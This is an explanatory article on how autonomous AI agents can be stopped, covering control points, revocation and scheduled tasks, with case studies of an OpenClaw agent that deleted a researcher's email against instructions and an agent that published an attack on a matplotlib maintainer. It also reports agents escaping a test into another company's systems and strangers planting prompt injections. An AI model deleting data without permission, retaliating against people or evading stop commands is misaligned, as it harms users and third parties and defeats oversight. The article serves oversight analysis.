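# Who can stop an autonomous AI agent: kill switches, scheduled actions and standing permissions

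## What stopping an agent involves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or paying for something. Older chat assistants carry out one request and then wait for the next message, but many agents now on sale keep working without one. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, describes the company's new personal assistants as "always-on agents", and ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide have been able to have one since December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the everyday example of a television that drops in price after its owner has bought it. The dot notices the drop and looks up the shop's price-match policy before the owner hears about it, then starts a refund request once the owner approves.

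*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms, an arriving email or a changed database record can start an agent, which then finishes the job with no person involved.

### A morning assistant

In an invented example, Ines runs a small pottery studio and has set up an AI assistant to do three jobs. It sorts the studio's mail and answers routine enquiries at seven every morning. It reorders clay and packing boxes when they run low, spending up to $300 a month. It also posts new photographs to the studio's public account whenever they appear in a shared folder.

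Ines is the *user*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. She is also the *operator*, whoever sets up and runs the agent. In a company, the user and the operator are often different people. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or hosts the agent. The mail host, the supplier's shop, the social network and the bank are *receiving services*, the services on which the agent acts.

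The seven o'clock run is a *scheduled action*, one the agent starts by itself at a set time, at intervals or when an event occurs. The posts that follow new photographs are scheduled actions too. The $300 allowance is a *standing permission*, an authorisation that covers many future actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. The opposite is an *approval gate*, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's decision. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, this can be a card that shows the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny or allow it. Ines put no gate on orders within the allowance because she doesn't want to approve each order of boxes.

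A single approval can turn into a standing permission without the user quite noticing. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot asks before it logs in to a website with a saved password, but once the user approves, it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

The assistant presents a *credential* or *token*, a digital key that shows it may act, to each receiving service. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes between the model and the program that carries out its requests. The model never sends mail itself but produces a request to send it, which an ordinary program with access to the account carries out. Conventional measures (revoking a key, closing an account, cutting a connection) therefore work on the program, whatever the model produces.

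### Seven places to stop it

Ines, her provider and the companies she deals with can each stop some part of the assistant.

| Place | Who holds the control | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Ines, or anyone whose messages reach the model | The next steps, if the model follows the instruction | The schedule, every credential, requests already sent |
| The running process | The operator, or the provider if it hosts the program | This morning's run | Tomorrow's run, the credentials, work handed to other services |
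| The schedule | Whoever can edit the timer or trigger | Future starts from that entry | The run in progress, and other triggers such as the photo folder |
| The credential | The service that issued it, usually at the account owner's request | Later use of that key | Other keys, and work the service has already accepted |
| Access to the model | The model's provider | New output from the model | The program, with its requests already issued |
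| The receiving service | The mail host, shop or social network | The assistant's activity on that service | Everything it does elsewhere |
| The payment account | Ines and her bank or card issuer | New charges | Mail, posts, and orders already paid for |

Perez gives a comparable list of six sites, including the servers, the processors and the power supply, but does not claim it is complete. It omits the schedule and the payment account, which a studio owner controls. She has no control over a data centre's power supply, though the list's emphasis may be right for a regulator facing a dangerous system.

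Most people probably try typing "stop" first, but it is the weakest control in the table. The model receives the word as more text, and nothing outside the model enforces it. An agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal agents, kept deleting its owner's email after the owner told it to stop. This control is also available to anyone who can get a message to the agent. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

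A button that ends the program is more reliable, if the agent has one. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), although all four run autonomously. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products, so these agents may have undocumented stop buttons, but those would be of little use to someone in a hurry. Some business platforms only let people stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, and people understandably hesitate to use such broad controls.

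The person watching an agent cannot always revoke its credentials. Ines connected her own mail account and can disconnect it. But according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent working in the workplace chat service Slack generally relies on connections that are shared or that its builder configured, because Slack cannot pause a run for somebody to log in. A colleague who sees that agent misbehave in a channel may be unable to disconnect the accounts it uses.

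Sources also differ on how far a revocation reaches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal architecture around agents, describes revocation as invalidating every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of *sub-agents*, the helper agents that take on parts of an agent's work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists derived credentials among the things that revoking a token leaves active. The two papers are probably describing different systems, one designed so that revoking a credential also revokes those derived from it, and one using the ordinary standard for web logins, under which a service stops accepting the token it was told about. Users can't tell from a "disconnect" button which kind of system they are using.

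The provider's control over the model is strong but blunt. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until July 1. A similar withdrawal would cut off Ines's assistant along with every other program that depends on the model, harmless or not. Her program would still be running, and it might soon have a working model again, since nine of the thirty agents in the Index let the user pick a model from another provider.

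Receiving services are the only ones in the table that can act without knowing whose agent it is. In July 2026, about seven hundred OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI needed another four days to work out that the agents were its own. The social network could likewise suspend the studio's account without having heard of Ines's provider. Recognising that a user is an agent is harder, though. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of thirty agents publish stable identifying details that a website can use to verify them, and that six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

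A "kill switch" is a control meant to halt an agent at once, and the term could apply to nearly any row of the table. A guide from the trade publication TechTarget uses it for controls that cut off quite different things: a manual button on a dashboard, a hard stop that closes network connections and revokes keys, a quarantine that suspends one session, and a circuit breaker that trips automatically when, for example, spending passes a limit. According to the guide, the control must sit outside the model's own reasoning so that it works whether or not the model cooperates, which rules out the first row.

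### Pausing, cancelling, revoking, expiring

Suppose Ines looks at her phone at 7:04 a.m. The assistant has sorted forty messages, answered six, and sent the supplier an order for $90 of boxes. It is now drafting a seventh reply, to a customer she would much rather answer herself.

If she *pauses* it, the work stops in place and she can resume it later. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* promises that users can pause at any time. Pausing keeps the draft, the schedule and the keys, so it suits someone who wants to look before deciding. It is a poor choice for someone who has already decided to stop the agent for good, because a tap on "resume" brings everything back.

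If she *cancels*, she ends the current task or run, but a new one starts tomorrow at seven. Even today's may not end at once. Zhu and Wang point out that two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, both treat cancellation as a request. The reply "cancelled" means that the other side has accepted the request or tried to act on it. Whether the request stops the task depends on how far the task has got. A task that is only a proposal is easy to drop, but one that another service has accepted may already be in that service's queue, and one that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation arrives.

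To *revoke* a permission or credential is to withdraw it so that the service refuses later use of it. Ines can revoke the mail key and leave the program running, and the mail host will then refuse to send the seventh answer. Of her three choices, only revoking also stops the agent from sending mail tomorrow. The agent can still use the shop and the social network, which have separate keys.

*Expiry* is the automatic end of a permission or schedule unless someone renews it. It doesn't help at 7:04, when Ines wants to stop the agent immediately, but it works even when nobody is looking at a phone. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived credentials limit how long an agent's authority can outlast whoever was supposed to control it. If Ines fell ill, a key that lapsed after thirty days would end the agent's access without her.

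None of these can recall the six answers. A sent email or a captured payment is an *effect*, a change outside the agent that the agent cannot undo alone. Perez calls such changes "the blind spot of stop" and includes orders, calendar entries and altered records, even records in systems the operator owns. Repair is sometimes possible. TechTarget's guide describes rollback mechanisms that return files or a database to an earlier safe state, and the forty sorted messages can be moved back to the inbox in much the same way. But the supplier has to agree to cancel the order for the boxes, and a wrong answer cannot be taken back once a customer has read it. Repair is a new action, separate from the stop, and often someone else has to take it. Only a gate before the action prevents the effect, and Ines gave up those gates for routine mail when she asked for an assistant that would not bother her.

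### Three conditions for a stop that works

An agent can be stopped only if someone knows it is running, that person has a control, and the control reaches everything the agent started. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Knowing which tasks are still active can be difficult. Ines remembers the mail job because she sees its results daily, but she may forget the photo trigger, which can sit idle for months and then post something. The product may not help her keep track. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they hit a limit. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to review app permissions regularly, but they have to remember to do so.

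A person can be near a stop control without effectively having one. Perez uses an escalator as the simplest case of a stop, and describes an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026. A man lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. A few people tried to help, but none reached for the marked red stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. If this can happen with such a simple machine, a setting three menus deep in a colleague's account is hardly a control for the person who sees the trouble.

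Perez also gives a rough idea of which condition is missing in practice. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 entries that Perez kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been feasible, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked somebody with the authority to act, while cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. The database presumably misses many agents that somebody stopped quietly and in time, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons.

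Reach is the condition that a careful user can fail to meet even when doing everything right. Zhu and Wang construct a case that applies easily to the studio. Suppose the assistant passes the job of ordering boxes to a purchasing agent that Ines shares with the weaver next door. At 7:03 the purchasing agent accepts the job into its queue and reserves stock at the supplier. At 7:04 Ines cancels the run and gets a confirmation. She then revokes the assistant's token and checks that the program has exited. All three reports are true, but at noon the purchasing agent still turns the reservation into an order.

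Ines could also have the purchasing agent shut down, but then her neighbour, the weaver, would unfairly lose a yarn delivery. She needs a way to stop everything the shared agent is doing or has arranged on her authority without affecting her neighbour's orders. For that to work, the purchasing agent must have recorded whose permission each job depends on, and the supplier must refuse the reserved order when it comes. It is even harder to prove afterwards that nothing she authorised remains anywhere, and an acknowledged cancellation does not prove this.

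## The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email after it was told to stop

Probably the best-known failure to stop an agent so far involved a simpler arrangement than Ines's, with one person, one agent and one computer. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She ran an agent on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to mail, files and chat apps from the owner's machine. Hers ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she gave it orders from a chat app on her phone. On February 23, 2026, she wrote on X that it had deleted mail from her inbox despite an instruction to ask first, and that she couldn't stop it from the phone. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

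Nearly all the evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the main ones on his blog. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* could not independently verify the story, and a writer at PC Gamer (2026) wondered whether any of it was real. It probably was, because the details fit the way OpenClaw's code handled messages that month, including which of Yue's phrases the code would have missed.

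### Three minutes in the inbox

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on what she called a toy inbox without problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was archiving old mail from some other accounts when she added her real inbox to the job. She asked it to check that inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". So the agent already had permission to move mail in the other accounts, and the instruction to wait was an exception for one inbox.

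The screenshot on Willison's blog starts at 6:00 p.m., with the agent issuing commands to search the inbox and put mail in the trash. One command, which the agent's comment labelled "Nuclear option", covered everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the programs there. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message in which she told the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host".

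Accounts of the damage differ widely. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted the entire inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* puts the loss at thousands of messages, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts it at more than 200. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

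The only figure in Yue's own material is the agent's statement, when she confronted it, that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". This is the agent's description of its own run rather than a count, and it combines archived mail, which is only out of sight, with mail in the trash. "Entire inbox" overstates what the commands she showed would remove, since they spared recent mail and the keep list. The posts are evidence that the agent actually moved hundreds of messages without permission, an unknown share of them to the trash, where Gmail normally holds mail for 30 days before erasing it.

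Çıtak also writes that the agent recognised its error and then stopped by itself. But according to Yue's message, she killed the processes first and the agent apologised afterwards.

### How a summary can lose an instruction

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its *context window*, and has no other record of the session in view. At each step, the program sends the model the conversation so far, including every email fetched and the output of every command, so a big inbox fills the window quickly.

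When the context window is nearly full, OpenClaw compacts the conversation by condensing the older part into a summary and keeping the recent messages intact. The documentation in place before the incident describes compaction as on by default (OpenClaw, 2026). After compaction, the model receives the summary and the recent messages instead of the full history. A later version of the documentation, OpenClaw's *Compaction*, adds that the full conversation stays on disk. This helps anyone investigating afterwards but doesn't affect the model's next step.

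Yue's instruction came before the flood of mail, so it would have been in the part that the software condensed. A summary of that session would probably focus on which accounts the agent had cleaned, which messages to keep and what remained to do. If it left out the seven words about waiting, the agent would have continued the clean-up without that condition, and nothing would have alerted her. TechCrunch suggests a slightly different explanation, that the agent fell back on its instructions from the toy inbox.

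This diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files. She wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is very weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just restated the rule. From her phone, she couldn't have told whether a summary had dropped the rule or the model had disregarded it.

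Several people told Yue to put such rules in a memory file instead, because its contents survive compaction. The agent did this itself afterwards, writing down that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule is safer there, but the model may still fail to follow it.

An approval gate is part of the program, not the conversation, so it would have held each request to trash mail until Yue approved it, regardless of what the summary left out. OpenClaw already had a similar feature, "exec approvals", which can make the program ask before running a command outside an approved list. The release notes from that week list repairs to it (OpenClaw, 2026). Researchers have measured other ways such gates fail, but losing a line of conversation doesn't disable them. A read-only mail key would have been simpler still, and it would have been enough because Yue wanted only suggestions.

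### Why the messages waited

During a run, an agent's model makes requests and receives results in a loop until it has nothing more to request. OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation from July 2026 explains that a session can have only one active run at a time, because two runs working on the same files would conflict. A message that arrives during a run therefore can't start another one.

In February, an ordinary message probably waited until the whole run ended. OpenClaw's current default, called steering, arrived only with a release at the end of April (OpenClaw Newsletter, 2026). With steering, the program passes a new message to the model after the current batch of commands finishes and before the model's next step. It doesn't interrupt a running command. If that command is a loop that trashes mail until nothing old remains, "Do not do that" reaches the model only after the mail is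 gone. Users can choose a mode called "interrupt", in which any new message aborts the active run, but they have to know about it beforehand.

The chat app can make the wait more confusing. According to the same documentation, apps that support a typing indicator show it as soon as a message joins the queue, so someone begging an agent to stop may see the dots that normally mean a reply is coming. The coverage mostly describes the agent as ignoring Yue, but quite possibly the model had not received any of her messages when she reached the Mac mini.

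### Whether "stop" would have worked

One X user told Yue, in a reply quoted by PC Gamer, that the agent would have aborted whatever it was doing if she had "just said 'stop'". The code history largely supports this.

OpenClaw checks each incoming message for a stop command before treating it as conversation. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made just after the incident, shows the old and new lists of stop words. The old list had six: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The typed command "/stop" also worked. Capitalization didn't matter, but the whole message had to be one of those words, so adding even an exclamation mark prevented a match.

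| Message | Before the change | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" (sent by Yue) | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" (sent by Yue) | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" (sent by Yue) | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| "stop" | Stops the run | Stops the run |
| "stop!" | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| "please do not do that" | Ordinary message | Ordinary message |

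In *Agents*, an earlier change to the same code, the program responds to a matching message by first checking that the sender has the right to give commands. It then aborts the run, clears the messages waiting behind it and stops any sub-agents, all without involving the model. The typed "stop", the weakest control in Section 1, is therefore two controls in OpenClaw, a request to the model and a switch in the program, which share a text box.

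So a bare "stop" would very likely have ended Yue's run, provided it got past the message queue, which stop commands hadn't always done. Clawdbot's *fix* for commands sent during active runs, made before the project was renamed OpenClaw, let stop words bypass the queue on Telegram. Yue's screenshot looks more like WhatsApp, and the fix doesn't establish how her app behaved. Programs that the agent has started in the background also need a separate kill command. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the user asks the agent to run that command, so stopping them again depends on the model. If such a program was deleting the email, "stop" might have halted the agent but not the deletions. Killing every process on the Mac mini would stop both the agent and any programs it had started.

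### User error or design fault

Yue took the blame, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Her verdict is defensible. She gave the agent the power to delete email when she wanted only suggestions, and relied on a chat instruction to restrain it. The words that stop the agent were in OpenClaw's published FAQ, but she had not learned them before connecting important email. According to The Daily Star, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had also warned people that the tool was unfinished.

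OpenClaw's design was arguably at fault. It takes orders in everyday language but accepted only an exact word for the most urgent order, which was to stop. People tend to add words under pressure. Each of Yue's attempts was clearer to a human reader than the last, but none worked. The program also showed no message explaining what to type, although a fixed reply such as "send stop by itself to abort" would have been easy to add. OpenClaw's browser interface had a Stop button, which would have avoided the wording problem, but Yue was using a messaging app on her phone.

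Strict matching prevents accidental aborts. "Stop sending me these newsletters" is a normal thing to tell a mail agent, and a program that aborted whenever it detected the word "stop" would be maddening. But an unwanted abort only means starting a job again, which is much less harmful than the hundreds of emails deleted here after a missed one. A program could reasonably pause and ask the user whether to abort when a short message in the middle of a run contains "stop" or "don't".

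On balance, the agent was able to delete Yue's mail because of choices she made, but it continued after she objected mostly because of how it was designed. The maintainers changed the code quickly, so they seem to have accepted at least the point about the design.

### What OpenClaw changed

The first version of the fix expanded the list of stop phrases from six to twenty and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. Two of the additions, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", were Yue's exact words. The list left out her "do not do that", and the change included a test to confirm that this phrase would not stop a run. By the time release 2026.2.24 came out, the maintainers had added that phrase too, along with stop phrases in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The OpenClaw Newsletter covered both the release and Yue's story on February 25, two days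 after her post.

According to the release notes, the update works by "preserving strict standalone matching", so the program still compares the whole message with a list, though a longer one. The list has since changed again. OpenClaw's current documentation includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait", one of the original six words, perhaps because people often say it without meaning to abort anything. A user who learned the words in February may now try one that no longer works.

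With steering, the April change, an objection that doesn't use the word "stop" can reach the model sooner than it could have reached Yue's, but it works only if the model acts on it. After a successful "stop", as after any cancelled run, the agent keeps its mail key, and another message or one of OpenClaw's timed wake-ups can start it again.

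## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

Earlier that month, another OpenClaw agent targeted Scott Shambaugh. Unlike Yue, he couldn't run to the machine it ran on, because he didn't know where it was or who owned it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. On February 10, 2026, he turned down a change from the agent, which was called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him by name and kept running for another six days.

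Most of the story comes from Shambaugh's four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's public activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, supports much of his account. The only source for the operator's side is one anonymous statement.

### A rejected change and a blog post

According to Shambaugh's first post, people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they had begun to require a human who could show they understood each change. The agent picked a task that Shambaugh had written up for newcomers. *PR #31132*, on the online reference Longterm Wiki, keeps a partial copy of the agent's proposal, which swapped one function for another and cut the time for a small operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was for human contributors.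 The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having anyway.

According to its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar speed improvements himself, and wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy. It published the post through GitHub Pages, GitHub's website hosting service, and linked to it under the closed proposal. The agent logged these steps under "Counterattack" and wrote that they created a "permanent public record". It planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded and perhaps to appeal to the other maintainers.

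The post ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact, attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. He answered in the code discussion that such attacks would normally mean an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. The agent posted an apology within days, but the attack stayed online.

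### How the operator ran it

In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and had its own accounts. It ran inside a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's files. This setup protected the operator from the agent, but there was no similar safeguard for anyone else.

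By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to read a checklist and decide whether anything needs doing, according to *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University. The operator also had the agent create *cron* jobs, which start a program at set times, much like the scheduled tasks in mainstream assistants. The agent used them to check GitHub for mentions, find new projects, propose changes and answer comments. It was to set up such timers for "almost everything" and manage them itself, so the operator may not have known what was on the schedule at any given moment.

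The operator deliberately supervised the agent very little. The agent kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. It still messaged the operator about comments on its proposals, and the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Apparently the agent was using these messages as an informal approval step before replying to people, and the operator told it to stop. The operator also lost track of the file that defined the agent's personality, which the agent could edit, and doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added.

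The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The operator wrote that they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding lines suggest a missing "not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its post, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the activity record in the third post on The Shamblog. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Given that schedule, even 5% seems too high for a human impostor. But the record can't show whether the operator directed the attack, because it covers only GitHub and the operator could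 have sent private instructions at any point in those 59 hours. This matters for stopping the agent, because only a careless operator might act on a complaint; a hostile one would not.

### Who could have stopped it

The operator had nearly every control described in Section 1. They could have shut down the virtual machine, deleted the timers, revoked the agent's access to GitHub or taken down the post. They knew there was trouble because the agent had told them, yet they let it run for six days and never explained why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would play out to stop it. Because the operator could switch off the machine, a comment from the agent's account was wrong to argue that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its standing instructions.

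Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the day before his fourth post its GitHub account had gone inactive. The operator presumably shut it down, since the agent's last posts include one titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". But outsiders could see only the account, so they couldn't confirm that the program behind it was off.

Shambaugh had identified MJ Rathbun as an agent before the attack appeared, but he didn't know who ran it. He and the other maintainers could close its proposals and block its account from the project. They could also lock the discussion, and NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that they did. In a statement, the operator argued that being able to close proposals and block the account was protection enough. But the harm came through a blog that the maintainers didn't control, and a block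 would have covered only matplotlib while the agent went on submitting code to other projects. To find the operator, Shambaugh had to use his blog to ask anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

Other people tried to stop the agent by posting text for it to read. Two commenters on The Shamblog said that strangers had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One of them also reported many prompt injections, which are pieces of text written so that a model will mistake them for instructions. The agent carried on for days. Instead, the string may well have stopped the chatbots that Shambaugh asked to research his case. They kept breaking off, which he had blamed on their safety filters.

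GitHub was the only outsider that could have stopped most of the agent's visible activity, because it hosted both the code and the blog. It could have suspended the account, which would have ended the proposals and comments, and taken the website offline. The program would still have been running, though, and could have published through an account elsewhere. GitHub also had a better chance than Shambaugh of finding the operator. Its terms allow a machine account only if a human accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for its actions, although the email address may not reveal the person's real name.

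Shambaugh reports no action by GitHub. He asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. GitHub could have left the account's pages up and still stopped the agent from acting on the platform by revoking the account's access tokens.

The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. A provider that noticed something wrong could have cut the operator off, but the agent would have continued on another provider's model. OpenClaw can also use a model on the owner's own computer, which no provider can withdraw. Shambaugh could not easily complain to a provider either, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the underlying model as unidentified.

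A provider had a better chance to intervene earlier, when its model could have refused to write the post. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. This agent's model complied, although the agent's personality file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around safeguards. The file was a page of plain English that told the agent, among other things, to have strong opinions and not to be "an asshole".

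### What stays published

Shutting down the agent did not remove the post. A web page is a file on a host's server, which sends it to anyone who requests it, whether or not the program that wrote it still exists. On March 20, about a month after the agent became inactive, Longterm Wiki could still fetch the agent's apology from the blog and now has its own copy.

The attack had also affected what other people wrote. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion. Then the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. He guesses that a chatbot made them up because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and retracted the article, but Shambaugh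 links to an archived copy as evidence.

The operator or GitHub could have deleted the original post. So could the agent, whose log mentions deleting and reposting a comment to correct a web address. A victim has less power, because US law generally shields a host from liability for what its users post, so removal depends mostly on the host's own rules. A GitHub moderator would have had to decide whether a harsh post about a maintainer's decision was harassment or only unfair criticism. Deleting the post would not have removed the archives, the screenshots or any copies of the blog's files that other users had made.

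Removal can also hurt the person attacked, who may need the original to show what they are answering if copies and rumours outlive it. That is a good reason for Shambaugh to want the account preserved. A correction at the top of the post, with a link to his reply, might have served him better than deletion. The agent apologised on a separate page, which a reader following a link to the attack could easily miss.

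### An identifier that leads to a person

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to an owner, and wants to require platforms to enforce them. Alan Chan and colleagues had already proposed a similar form of identification in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that lets the people dealing with it look up information about it. One of the problems the paper begins with is very close to Shambaugh's: a system malfunctions and nobody knows whom to contact to shut it down. The paper considers identifiers most justified where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

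MJ Rathbun's website already said that it was an agent, so an "AI" label would have added nothing. The maintainers needed a link to its operator. If GitHub had required one before an agent could propose code, they could have asked the operator to stop the agent. The link would also have established who was entitled to answer. Without it, Shambaugh had to improvise a test in which anyone claiming to be the operator would prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Companies keep internal registers of the agents they run, but these don't help people outside the company.

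This case gives a reason to keep operators' names private. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. A public directory would have given the operator's name to every angry reader, and it would also expose people whose agents had done nothing wrong. A registrar could instead hold the name, release it only under a court order, and pass messages to the operator, as some web-domain companies do for owners who want privacy. The public doesn't need the name, because a working message relay is enough for stopping an agent. The registrar could still leak its sensitive list or give up names too readily.

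Evasion is harder to deal with. Someone planning harassment would leave the identifier off or use a stolen one, and MJ Rathbun's operator had already taken steps to keep any one company from seeing everything. Chan and colleagues look to incentives for adoption, and a service can create one by refusing or restricting agents that lack an identifier. This works on agents that are identifiable as agents, but Staufer and colleagues found that others look like ordinary human visitors. A site that can't tell the difference would have to demand identification from everyone, which would extend the loss of privacy to people who have never run an agent.

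So identifiers would probably help more with careless operators than hostile ones, and Shambaugh's own estimate was that he was most likely dealing with a careless one. But a complaint would have told this operator little new, since the agent had already reported the reaction to its post. The complaint would need to be backed by enforcement. For instance, GitHub could give an operator a day to respond and then freeze the agent's access.

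## Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, Claude and other personal assistants

Mainstream assistants offer timers much like MJ Rathbun's, usually with a page where the owner can see and pause each one. The timers differ mainly in what happens if the owner never opens that page. Even within Anthropic's products, one kind of schedule deletes itself after a week, while another runs until somebody switches it off or its account lapses.

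An hourly task runs 168 times a week and 8,760 times a year.

| How often the task runs | In 3 days | In 7 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 3 | 7 | 365 |
| Every hour | 72 | 168 | 8,760 |
| Every 30 minutes (OpenClaw's default wake-up) | 144 | 336 | 17,520 |
| Every minute (the shortest interval in Claude Code) | 4,320 | 10,080 | 525,600 |

Most runs of a forgotten task probably do very little. But suppose, for illustration, that an hourly task makes a mistake on one run in a thousand. It has about a 15% chance of making at least one mistake in its first week, and over a year its owner should expect about nine mistakes.

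### Loops that delete themselves

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which developers often use in a terminal, a window for typing commands. Its "/loop" command repeats an instruction at intervals, for example to check every ten minutes whether a program has finished building. The developer can set the interval or let Claude choose a delay of one minute to one hour after each round.

Every recurring loop expires seven days after it is created, even if the developer reads its results every day. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A developer who needs the loop for longer has to cancel it and create it again.

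A walkthrough by the-gigi in *Claude Code Deep Dive* shows that the limit was three days in March 2026, shorter than it is now. At that time, closing the terminal also erased every loop. Now it only stops them from running, and Claude Code restores unexpired fixed-interval loops if the developer later resumes the session. Both changes make loops more useful for long jobs, but a little easier to forget.

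Ctrl+C could easily mislead people, because in many terminal programs it ends whatever is running. In a Claude Code session that runs in the background, pressing it twice while Claude is idle only detaches the developer from the session, and a loop whose timing Claude chooses keeps running. To stop the loop, the developer has to press Esc first. This works well for people who have read the documentation, as does OpenClaw's list of stop words, but others may not know about it.

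Developers can also ask Claude to list or cancel loops. For firmer control, they can use a setting that disables the scheduler, which stops existing loops from running regardless of what the model does.

An expiry date limits how long a loop runs, but not what it does while it runs. If the developer types "/loop" without an instruction, Claude works through a built-in list of chores, such as answering review comments and fixing failed tests. The list permits irreversible actions, such as deletions, only when they continue work already authorised in the conversation. This restriction is sensible, but an approval could still cover a deletion made days later.

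### Cloud tasks with every account attached

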